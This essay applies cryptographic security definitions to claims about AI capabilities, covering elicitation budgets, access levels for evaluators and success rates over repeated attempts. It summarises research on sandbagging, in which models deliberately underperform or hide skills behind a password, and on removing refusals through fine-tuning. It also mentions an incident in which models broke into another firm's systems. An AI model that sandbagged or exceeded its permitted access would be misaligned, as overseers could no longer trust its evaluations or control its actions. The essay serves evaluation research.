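One example is P-256, a standard elliptic curve used for digital signatures and for setting up encrypted connections. A public key is a point on the curve, and an attacker tries to find the secret number that produced it. The usual attack follows "walks" from point to point. Each point determines the next, so two walks that reach the same point are identical from then on, and a suitable meeting lets the attacker compute the secret. This takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

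An attacker who prepares can do the following:

1. Before choosing a target, run about 2⁸⁶ long walks from starting points whose secret numbers are known, and store where each one ends.
2. Start a new walk from the target's public key. Within about 2⁸⁷ steps, it has roughly a one in four chance of running into a prepared walk and following it to its end.
3. Look up that end point in the table and compute the secret number.

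Steps 2 and 3 take on the order of 2⁸⁶ operations, so by the standard definition P-256 has only about 86 bits of security. But step 1 takes about 2¹⁷⁰ operations, some four trillion times as many as breaking a key in the usual way. Bernstein and Lange say that users have nothing to worry about. They object to the definition because it makes the curve look far weaker than it is.

Bernstein and Lange calculate that even if an attacker spreads the preparation over 2⁴⁰ targets, about a trillion, it still takes 2¹³⁰ steps per target, which is more than the usual attack. They also argue that underestimating the computation an attack needs can make users less secure, because users have limited resources for security and must choose between systems, and the underestimate is larger for some systems than for others. In their example, someone using the signature scheme DSA adjusts two key sizes to balance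 two attacks that nobody could prepare, and loses several bits of security against real attacks.

Similarly, an AI developer that assumed attackers get unlimited fine-tuning for free might neglect the models that are already cheap to misuse.

### How to charge for preparation

Bernstein and Lange consider four changes to the definition and recommend two. They reject measuring an attack by the number of simple logic gates it needs. A single lookup in a large table would then take many gates, but an attacker can do many lookups in one batch, so the prepared attacks would still need relatively few. They also reject requiring one attack to work against a whole family of schemes. That would rule out the prepared attacks, but cryptographers would no longer have a definition of security for AES or P-256 itself.

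The first change they recommend is to measure an attack by multiplying the chip area it needs by the time it takes. Memory then counts toward the total, because the attacker could have filled the same area with processors. Storing a table of 2⁸⁶ entries for 2⁸⁶ steps brings the product for the P-256 attack to about 2¹⁷¹, far above the usual 2¹²⁸. Rearranging the attack brings it back down to 2¹²⁸, but the preparation then gives no advantage.

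The other recommended change, called constructivity, is more useful for AI. Under the standard definition, a scheme is insecure if there is an attack A within the resource limit. Under the new one, there must also be an algorithm B that prints A, with limits on the size of B, the resources used to run B and the resources used to run A. Without the limit on size, B could simply contain a copy of A and print it using almost no resources.

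Bernstein and Lange accept that one can question whether real attackers are small algorithms. A human brain is small compared with code-breaking machines, but many people working together have written gigabytes of software.

In a capability claim, B corresponds to what the elicitor does before an attempt, such as writing a scaffold, fine-tuning the model or searching for a prompt. A corresponds to the finished set-up working on the task. Capability claims also need a counterpart to the limit on B's size, because a prompt containing a working exploit would make almost any model "able" to break into a network. An elicitor should therefore report what it started with as well as how much compute it used.

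### The effect of larger budgets

In June 2026 researchers at AISI published a broad study of how results depend on spending during an attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, and seven benchmarks. Six models took the five main benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, on command-line tasks
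- SWE-Bench Pro, on real software projects
- FrontierMath, on advanced mathematics
- HealthBench, on clinical questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, on expert knowledge in many fields

For AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles and its 32-step network attack, the researchers reused earlier results from ten and five models.

On the main benchmarks, each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Whenever the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so a run could continue beyond the model's context window. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run stopped if a second model judged three in a row to be equivalent. Every model made five runs per task with feedback on its answers and five without.

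McFadyen and colleagues plot a cumulative success curve. For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used by the time of the first correct answer. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so there sᵢ is the best score.) Then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve at budget t is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose that three runs out of five first succeed after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens and the other two fail. The curve rises to 20% at 1 million, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 8 million. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget. It is the closest thing in AI evaluation to a cryptographer's advantage function, though for only one elicitor.

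The curve cannot fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The main results therefore apply to an elicitor who can pick out the right answer from several.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
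|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The spread around the two large gains is almost as big as the gains themselves, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are less surprising because their usual budgets were already high and the study less than doubled them. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

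HealthBench is harder to interpret. Increasing its token budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect, but practically every run stopped because the model kept giving the same answer, and at most 0.5% of runs used up their tokens. The results show that these models ran out of new answers in this scaffold, but they provide little evidence about what 10 million tokens of work on a clinical question would achieve. A bounded inability claim should therefore give the computation that the model used as well as the amount it was allowed.

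All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag puzzles at the largest budget of 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at its largest budget of 10 million, so neither benchmark showed a ceiling. In an earlier analysis, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

A low token limit also understates the capabilities of newer models the most, because they tend to use extra tokens better. Most of their advantage in the study came from solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, rather than from needing fewer tokens. AISI estimates that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens, succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens extends this to tasks that take roughly 14 hours.

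### Feedback, and one long run against several short ones

In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit raised the success rate above that of the first answer by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without. The researchers had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't work through a list of options. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

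Someone searching for a cipher key can test every guess, so they always get this kind of feedback. Bernstein and Lange describe a table-based attack on AES that depends on it. The attacker can tell when a table has failed and tries the next until one gives the key. A model attacking a computer network can usually check whether it got in. But a person with an unsolved research question has nobody to tell them which answers are wrong, so the 25.2 points don't apply to them. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider feedback most realistic where an external check exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. In a security game, the checker would be a second oracle, and a claim should state how many times the model may query it.

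The researchers also compared spending the whole budget on one run with splitting it among ten shorter runs, at least one of which had to succeed. For this comparison, they counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above the median.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
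| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Fresh starts raised scores most on HealthBench, where longer runs barely helped. Splitting the tokens among several runs began to help there at a total of about 23,000 tokens, and on Humanity's Last Exam at about 219,000. On the other three benchmarks, where a model builds on its earlier work in a persistent environment, splitting helped only near the top of the tested range. Newer models generally benefited less from splitting, and three of them, including GPT-5.4, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

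Ten million tokens in one run and a million tokens in each of ten runs are different limits, even though the total is the same, and a capability claim should specify which one applies. NIST limited depth separately from total work for the same reason.

All these results come from one simple scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues present them as a lower bound on what more elaborate methods could achieve.

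### Tokens, operations, dollars and hours

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, but they don't all cost the same. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) used a model that charged $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, so they counted each token read as about a sixth of a token written. On 1,000 financial questions, they compared a system that answers in a single call with one that also plans and checks its work. With a budget of 1,000 weighted tokens, the simple system got 18% right and the elaborate one 0.1%, because planning used up the budget. With 1,500, the elaborate system led by 24% to 20.6%, and it stayed ahead at every larger budget tested, up to 42,000, so someone who tested only at 1,000 would have picked the wrong system for the larger budgets.

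The number of tokens a model uses on a problem is also a poor guide to how much computation the best algorithm needs. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five models 12 classic computer science problems, without tools. They ranked the problems by the tokens the models used and by the best algorithms' worst-case running time. The two rankings were nearly unrelated, with correlations of at most 0.21, where 1 would mean complete agreement. One model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting a list, which is easy for a computer, than at finding numbers in the list that add up to a given total, which has no known fast general method. Wu and colleagues suggest measuring a problem's difficulty for language models by the area above its curve of accuracy against tokens. A problem that models solve with few tokens scores near 0, and one that they never solve scores 1.

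Given a command line, the same models could have sorted the list with a one-line program. A model can also use a few thousand tokens to write a program that then runs for a week. A token count would not include the compute used by the running program, which would be almost all of the compute in an exhaustive key search.

A count of operations would cover both the model and its tools, and wouldn't change with prices. But outsiders can rarely make this count for a commercial model. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each parameter in use, which requires knowing the number of parameters, and the leading companies mostly keep that secret.

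A dollar figure can combine the cost of the model, the tools and the staff, and a person planning an attack or a defence wants to know that total. But prices depend on the date and the buyer. Somebody who has stolen a model pays for hardware and electricity instead of the developer's list price. Limits set in other units are also hard to convert into dollars. For example, Irregular capped its runs at 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the model acting and seeing the result. According to AISI, the average cost of such a run was under $1 for easier tasks and close to $100 for some hard ones.

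The number of hours an attack takes matters when a defender might notice it or change the system. Like MAXDEPTH, a time limit restricts how much sequential work an attacker can do, and adding machines doesn't raise that limit.

Evaluators should probably publish the raw quantities (tokens read and written, compute used by tools, and elapsed time) along with a price on a stated date. Readers can convert tokens into dollars later, but they can't recover the raw quantities from a single dollar figure.

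### Fine-tuning and tool-building

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare the value of preparation with its cost. It surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolds, and estimated how much more training compute would have given the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. The figures came from published results rather than new experiments, and they describe the models of 2023. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 1% is $1 million, which a company could afford but most criminals could not.

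Newer work confirms that preparation helps, but includes less information on how much compute it takes. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on easy problems before hard ones made it more accurate than training in random order, and it then used fewer tokens. Preparation reduced the compute needed for each later attempt, much as a stored table does for a code-breaker. The attack harness in Booz Allen's tests is another example of preparation that helped. Nolasque and colleagues count the tokens that planning and checking use on every question, but not the work of designing those steps.

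The more often the elicitor reuses preparation, the less it adds to the average cost of an attempt. If preparation costs P dollars and each of n attempts costs C dollars, the average is P/n + C per attempt. Rambus notes that most of the money for the DES machine went on one-time research and design. At its 1998 speed, the machine would find a key every 4.7 days on average, or about 230 keys in three years. The first key cost up to $250,000, but over three years the average would fall to about $1,100 per key, plus electricity and upkeep. If somebody spends $50,000 on fine-tuning a model and $10 on each attempt, a single attempt costs $50,010, while 10,000 attempts cost $15 each. So the argument that an attacker can spread the preparation over many targets, which failed for P-256, often works for AI.

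The model's original training is also done in advance, and it usually takes far more compute than any elicitor uses. A capability claim can leave out this compute and start counting when the elicitor gets access to the model, because the claim is about what people can do with a model that already exists.

Later elicitors may not even have to do their own preparation, because once somebody publishes a harness or a fine-tuned copy of the model, everyone else can use it. In Bernstein and Lange's terms, the algorithm B can now start with the published tool. Anyone making a claim that limits preparation should therefore state which tools were public at the time.

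### Falling prices

If the price of computation keeps falling, any budget in a capability claim will soon be out of date. A model that can't do a task for $10,000 this year might do it for $1,000 next year without changing. AISI similarly says that falling prices will let more people afford large token budgets.

Cryptographers have the same problem, and deal with it by dating their bounds and revising them. Six months after the DES machine's first success, EFF (1999) announced that it and a worldwide team of volunteers had found another key in under 23 hours. NIST regularly updates its advice on which key lengths to use. Its draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) discusses moving from a strength of 112 bits to 128, and gives more powerful computing as one reason for such changes. The next revision of NIST's general guide, *Recommendation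 for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), removes the time frames and refers readers to the other document for them, so NIST can change a date without rewriting the definitions.

The dates for retiring a security strength can change. NIST had planned to disallow public-key schemes of 112-bit strength from January 2031, according to a NIST passage reproduced by NAESB, an energy-industry standards body. Under the newer proposal, which Regenscheid (2026) summarises, NIST would only discourage them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. NIST proposed the later date because users also have to move to quantum-resistant schemes, not because 112-bit schemes had turned out to be stronger than expected.

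Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker must search, so a cryptographer can add enough bits to allow for decades of cheaper computing. Even DES, with its short key, was a federal standard for 21 years before EFF's machine broke it. Nobody can add such a margin to a model that is already public, so claims about AI models will need to expire much sooner, perhaps after months instead of decades.

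A change in price alone doesn't require new tests if the evaluator has published a curve of success rate against tokens used. When tokens become half as expensive, a reader with a fixed sum of money looks up the success rate at twice as many tokens. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each halving of the price would too, within the range AISI tested. A better scaffold or a new fine-tuning method changes the curve, so someone has to rerun the tests.

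## Access and queries

A security definition has to specify what the adversary may do with the system it attacks, as well as limit the adversary's computing time. Cryptographers distinguish several grades of access, and a scheme can be secure at one grade and fail completely at the next. Similarly, a claim that a model can't do something can hold at one grade of access and fail at another.

### Grades of attack on a cipher

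In a ciphertext-only attack, the weakest kind, the adversary sees only encrypted messages. In a known-plaintext attack, it also has the originals of some of them, which exhaustive key search requires. In a chosen-plaintext attack, it picks messages and sees them encrypted. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, it can also submit its own ciphertexts and see them decrypted.

Bellare and colleagues define security at the two higher grades with the same game. The adversary repeatedly submits pairs of equal-length messages. The oracle encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right one, and the adversary has to tell which.

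Deterministic encryption always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. It can be secure enough for the lowest grade. If a broker encrypts a single order, either "hold" or "sell", with a good block cipher, an eavesdropper can't tell which it was. But an adversary in the game can submit the pair ("hold", "hold") and then ("hold", "sell"). If the two ciphertexts match, the oracle is encrypting the left messages, and if they differ, it is encrypting the right ones. The adversary gets an advantage of 1 with two queries and almost no computing.

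Randomness fixes this. For each one-block message M, the sender picks a fresh random block r, computes F(r) with the block cipher and the secret key, and sends r along with C = F(r) ⊕ M. The ⊕ operation flips each bit of M where F(r) has a 1, so the receiver can recover M by computing F(r) and flipping the same bits back. Bellare and colleagues prove that a chosen-plaintext adversary gets at most twice the advantage it could get against the block cipher, plus a small term that grows with the number of queries.

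A chosen-ciphertext adversary breaks the same scheme easily:

1. It submits a block of zeros and a block of ones, and receives r and C.
2. It flips the last bit of C and asks the decryption oracle to decrypt the result. The rules only forbid it to submit a ciphertext exactly as the encryption oracle returned it.
3. Flipping a bit of C flips the same bit of the decrypted message. The answer is therefore 00…01 if the oracle encrypted the zeros and 11…10 if it encrypted the ones.

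The timing of access matters too. If the adversary loses the decryption oracle before it receives r and C, it could already have used the oracle to learn F for a million values of r, but the chance that the sender then picks one of those is a million in 2¹²⁸. In the stronger attack, called an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary keeps decryption access after the target ciphertext arrives.

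A chosen-plaintext adversary is a chosen-ciphertext adversary that makes no decryption queries. Security against chosen-ciphertext attacks therefore implies security against chosen-plaintext attacks, and an attack that works without decryption queries also works when they are allowed. However, Bellare and colleagues point out that chosen-plaintext security cannot be proved to imply chosen-ciphertext security in general.

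The security definitions count queries separately from running time. They also count encryption and decryption queries separately, along with the amount of text each kind returns. These distinctions matter because, in the randomised scheme, a single decryption query raises the adversary's advantage from nearly 0 to 1, and no realistic amount of extra computing has that effect.

### Kinds of access to a model

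Anyone with an account can send text to a commercial model and read its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that there are so many possible prompts that results depend heavily on which techniques the evaluator tries. Outside evaluators also typically work through an interface, testing model checkpoints before release, though some have received internal models or versions without refusals, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

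Some interfaces also report token probabilities. If a model gives the right one-word answer with probability 1/1,000, an elicitor who sees only text needs about a thousand attempts to see it once, while one who sees token probabilities can read the figure from a single query. Ordinary customers sometimes have this access. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), researchers had models rate research pitches. They obtained token probabilities from GPT-5.5 with one pass per pitch, but sampled reasoning models eight times. Outsiders can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, which gives companies a reason to withhold them.

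Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between the prompt and the answer. An elicitor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read them for signs that a model is holding back. The elicitor can also switch off parts of the network and see whether the answers improve. The developer's staff can do this, as can anyone who has the weights (the model's parameters). As of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had used this kind of full access on a closed model.

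Fine-tuning can bring out a model's existing capabilities with very little training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold 200 bytes, or about two lines of text, so the training can hardly have taught the model the skill. *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits of information in one training example can be enough to bring out a capability the model already has. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and the study of research pitches used OpenAI's service to train versions of GPT-4.1.

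Refusals are a common reason for low scores, and testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, often called "helpful-only", removes that reason. Developers have such versions and give some evaluators access to them. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists two usual elicitation methods, prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning a model for the particular dangerous task. The first is convenient because the same model can be used to test many capabilities.

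An elicitor with the full weights has all of this at once, since they can read activations, fine-tune the model and train away its refusals. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model by downloading it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after releasing such a model, the company can't add safeguards to the copies or take them back.

Access to a model's weights does not include tools, which the user has to supply separately. On a 2025 mathematics competition, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored 50.4% without tools and 72.9% with them at its lowest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, tools raised the score only from 92.5% to 97.9%. Tools can also lower performance, as when the smaller model's rating on competitive programming problems fell from 1366 to 1251 with a terminal at the lowest setting.

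Finally, an elicitor may have a checker that says whether an answer is right. A checker lets a model resubmit answers, which raised some scores in the AISI study, and it can also replace demonstrations in training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the capability. Without demonstrations, rewarding the model for better answers often worked too, but less reliably. Anyone whose task can be checked automatically, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, already has this kind of access.

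Evaluators should count queries to the model separately from queries to its target. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of professional-level security puzzles. They note that a well-resourced attacker may be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system. The provider of a commercial model also has a record of queries to it, and can slow them down or close the account. An attacker who has the weights avoids these limits and needs only computing time for each query.

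### Access levels for evaluators

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort access into three levels, which they match to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes the ones before it and covers what evaluators can do with the model, what they know, and how long they have.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, reasoning text, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
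| Information | Outline of training topics, system prompt, summary of the developer's own tests, description of safeguards | Settings for tools and sampling, detailed test methods | Breakdown of training data, design of the scaffold, full internal reports |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

(Gradients show how a small change in each parameter would change the result.)

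Information helps an evaluator interpret a failure, for instance by showing that an instruction in the system prompt caused it. Time determines which methods are practical. In a week or two, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try standard prompts, but they usually can't build a scaffold for the task or repeat tests that went wrong. Actual evaluations have often been shorter than any of the three levels requires. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

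An evaluator can also have plenty of one kind of access and none of another. In the summer of 2026, staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They were investigating an incident in which the company's models had broken into another firm's systems, but they could not query the model involved.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think that more of one kind of access generally can't make up for less of another. For example, a hidden trigger inside a model may be very hard to find from its answers, even for someone who has seen all the training data. But they allow that token probabilities can partly offset a short deadline, because evaluators who have them need fewer samples.

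Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured such trade-offs by simulating an auditor that trains a small neural network to examine a model. They independently varied how many of the model's layers the auditor could read, how many queries it could make, and how large its network was. For each combination, they recorded the best score among the designs they tried, so they could draw curves connecting combinations that scored equally well.

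How much access mattered depended on the task. Queries and computation mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another. For detecting lies by four language models, access to one layer was crucial, but access to further layers was not. These audits tested how models behave rather than what they can do, but evaluators could draw the same curves for capabilities. Like McFadyen and colleagues' curves, they would give lower bounds.

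Cryptographic grades are defined so that each includes the access allowed by the one below, and so are AL1 to AL3. Individual kinds of access aren't ordered this way. For example, a helpful-only model without internet access and the public version with a browser each allow something that the other doesn't. Even AL3 doesn't include everything available to somebody who has downloaded the weights. An AL3 evaluator knows more about the training data but, unlike that person, has a deadline and may have to work through an interface on the developer's servers.

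### The same model at two levels

Several experiments have tested the same model at two levels of access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), two teams of three or four researchers competed over sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose in a test. The first team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The second team had to find out which ones. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could prompt the models, read their answers and probe their activations, but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 worked examples. It then classified two of the five correctly.

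The team's task was to detect sandbagging, but a capability claim depends only on how well a model can perform, and fine-tuning made a large difference to that. Training on a single worked example lifted Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, above the level it reached with the password, while prompting had done little. The team ran out of time to try this on the other, Oak. Taylor and colleagues did so later, and Oak's score on the one task it sandbagged rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than undo the sandbagging.

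Some of the honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on a set of science questions, which led the team to mistake it for a sandbagger. The gain would have been useful to an evaluator measuring capability, because the model's first score had been too low, whatever the reason.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared access levels on four open models. They instructed each model to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly and then tried to recover its real performance. Some of their methods changed only the input, either by adding five worked examples to the prompt or by writing the first words of the answer. Others changed the weights, mainly by fine-tuning on correct answers. These are the results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%:

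| Model | No elicitation | Better of the two input methods | Best standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 28% | 74% |
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 31% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 64% |

An evaluator restricted to the input would have concluded that Llama barely does better than guessing. When Niyigaba and colleagues used activations to choose which small parts of the network to retrain, Llama improved further, to 77%, and its results varied much less from run to run.

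Qwen did better with worked examples in the prompt than with fine-tuning, whose results varied widely between runs. In another test on a Mistral model with a password, five examples in the prompt gave 58%, while the best standard fine-tuning gave only 39%. More access can't lower the best achievable score, since somebody with the weights can still write a prompt, but a method that uses the extra access may do worse than a simpler one. An evaluator with the weights should therefore report the best result from any method. For Qwen that was 76.5%, which Niyigaba and colleagues reached by putting worked examples in the prompt and switching off selected parts of the network.

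In all these experiments the researchers had made the models underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. The gpt-oss models are a more natural case. Before releasing them, OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a GPU budget of at least a million dollars, who could train the model further but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger model with OpenAI's own training methods, once for biology and once for cybersecurity.

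In biology, scores on many tests rose substantially. In cybersecurity, the improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and on simulated networks the model scored zero both before and after unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and using a web browser. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. It failed those tasks mostly because of general clumsiness, such as mismanaging its time or giving up too early, which OpenAI had already tried hard to fix in earlier training. Extra access raises a score only if it removes what was limiting the score, and evaluators often can't know whether it will until they try.

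### What carries over to other levels

The two rules from cryptography apply to capability claims as long as one level of access includes the other. If an elicitor succeeds through a public interface, somebody with the weights can succeed too. If elicitors fail with the weights, that is also evidence that users of the interface would fail. But if elicitors fail through the interface, even after thousands of queries, we can't conclude anything about somebody with the weights. Llama's 28% and 74% are an example.

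Releasing a model's weights invalidates any inability claim based on testing through an interface. The claim may still be true of people who use the interface, but nobody has to use it any more. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open-weight releases because the developers tested how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, even though attackers can change that version. Theft of the weights would have the same effect. A smaller change, such as adding a fine-tuning service or giving the model a browser, also gives users access that the evaluators didn't test.

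An inability claim covers only people who have no more access than the elicitors had in any respect, including time, so it should list every kind of access the elicitors had. Suppose evaluators can fine-tune a helpful-only model but have no internet access and only five days. They have more access to the model itself than the public does, but a member of the public has a browser and can keep trying for years, so the evaluators' failure doesn't bound what that person can do.

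The analogy with cryptography fails at the highest level of access. An adversary who has the secret key can decrypt everything, so nobody defines security for that case. A model has no such secret, and people who hold its weights may still be unable to make it do a task. With unlimited computing, though, they could keep training it until it became a different model. An inability claim about open weights is therefore only as good as the limit it sets on preparation. Wallace and colleagues stated this limit for gpt-oss, but they concede that their training data were small in scale and their scaffolds simple, so another attacker with the same budget might get further.

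## Success probability, baseline and advantage

A claim that specifies the elicitor's computing power and access must also specify a success probability. Cryptographers and AI evaluators use very different ones. Cryptographers worry about attacks that succeed with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, which LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as Negligible Success Probability* compares to getting a royal flush in two consecutive games of poker. AI evaluators often report the tasks on which a model succeeds half the time.

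METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the 50% figure partly because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly, according to Ord (2025) in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Nobody could measure a success rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ by running a model, since it would take about a trillion runs to see one success. But cryptographers worry about small probabilities mainly because attackers can often try again. EFF's machine for searching DES keys could try 2⁴⁰ keys in under 13 seconds.

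### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If Claude Mythos Preview's true success rate on AISI's network attack was 0.3, as estimated from its first ten attempts, at least one of ten new attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. At a success rate of p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is small, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3/p attempts give about 95%. A low success rate therefore offers little protection against somebody who can make 3/p attempts and tell when one has worked.

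The formula is only right if p is the same for every task. Here are three imaginary models that all score 30% on a benchmark with one attempt per task:

| Success rates on individual tasks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 60% | 30% | 85% | 98% |
| 100% on three tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

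Putting the average success rate into the formula gives too high an answer whenever success rates differ between tasks, and never one that is too low, because extra attempts help little on tasks the model nearly always solves.

Real models are somewhere in the middle of the table. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved the tasks in the last group half the time, its average would be 50%, and with ten attempts per task it would solve 67% of them at least once. The formula would predict 99.9%. METR launches only six runs per task, and a model with a 10% chance per run would fail all six more than half the time, so GPT-5 might solve some of the tasks in the "never" group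 if it had more attempts.

The same pattern appears across METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes these figures from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

The chance of success over repeated attempts also depends on whether the attacker keeps trying the same target. Suppose a model can always break into 30% of company networks and never into the others. A spy who needs one particular network has a 30% chance, however often they try. A criminal who will accept any network can move on after each failure, and has a 97% chance of getting into at least one of ten. Anyone making a claim about repeated attempts should therefore state whether the attempts are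 all on one task or each on a new one.

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI popularised a measure called pass@k for models that write programs. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. To estimate it, an evaluator runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n include a success:

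1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in six runs, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. Putting the observed rate of 2/6 into the simpler formula would give 70%, and that method is too low on average. Because pass@k works out the chance for each task before averaging, it handles a mixture of easy and impossible tasks correctly.

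### When retrying doesn't help

Pass@k gives credit for a correct answer even though the user may be unable to tell which answer is correct. If a model gives ten different answers to an open research question and one is right, a person picking at random has a 10% chance of choosing it. Voting can help only if the model tends to be right. On yes-or-no questions, taking the majority of three attempts raises a 60% success rate to 65% but lowers a 40% rate to 35%.

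In other cases the attacker can recognise success, but a failure has consequences. Suppose that each failed attempt has probability d of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker can succeed at once, or fail unnoticed and start again, so the overall chance of success P satisfies P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P. Solving for P gives

P = p/(p + (1 − p)d).

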